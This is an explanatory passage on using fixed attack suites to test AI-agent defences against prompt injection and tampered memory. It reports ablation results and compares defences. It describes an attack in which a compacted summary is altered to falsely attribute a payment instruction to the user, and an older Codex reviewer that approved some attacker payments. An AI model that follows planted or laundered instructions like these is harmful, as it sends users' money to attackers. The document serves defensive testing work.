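Graded suites are good for locating failures. Louck removed parts of TMA-NM one at a time and repeated the three versions of the attacks. Without source labels, attack success rates returned to 44%, 28% and 22%, about the same as with no defence. Without the route for confirming outside information, attacks still failed, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. Removing the log of decisions changed neither attack success nor task completion. In these tests, therefore, the labels stop the attacks, the confirmation route helps the agent complete legitimate tasks, and the log is useful only for later inspection. A developer can act on these findings without knowing the best possible attack.

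Suites can also compare defences under equal conditions. Giovanny and colleagues tested eight types of defence with the same attacks and scoring rules on Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite and GLM-4.5-Air. Three methods that check the integrity of stored history detected every altered history but no hostile instructions in the current prompt. Four older defences against prompt injection detected every such instruction but only 10% of altered histories, and they flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions. All seven would have had a perfect detection rate if each had been tested only on the attack it was built to stop, and the results would not have shown that the two groups protect different parts of the system. Such a comparison applies only to the attacks in the suite and cannot show which defence would do better against a new one.

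Fixed attacks can also catch regressions, which are faults that appear or return after an update. Because the attacks stay the same, a change in the results points to a change in the system. Giovanny and colleagues released their attacks as a regression suite for other developers. The compaction study similarly compared Codex's reviewer before and after a change by OpenAI, using a saved summary altered to falsely attribute a payment instruction to the user. The older version approved 5 of 33 payments to the attacker, and the newer version approved none of 33.

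The firm in the accounting example could keep a small set of laundering attacks and run them after every update. If a new version of its memory software stopped labelling which notes came from web pages, the attacks would start to succeed in the test, and the firm could restore the labels before the next invoice arrived.
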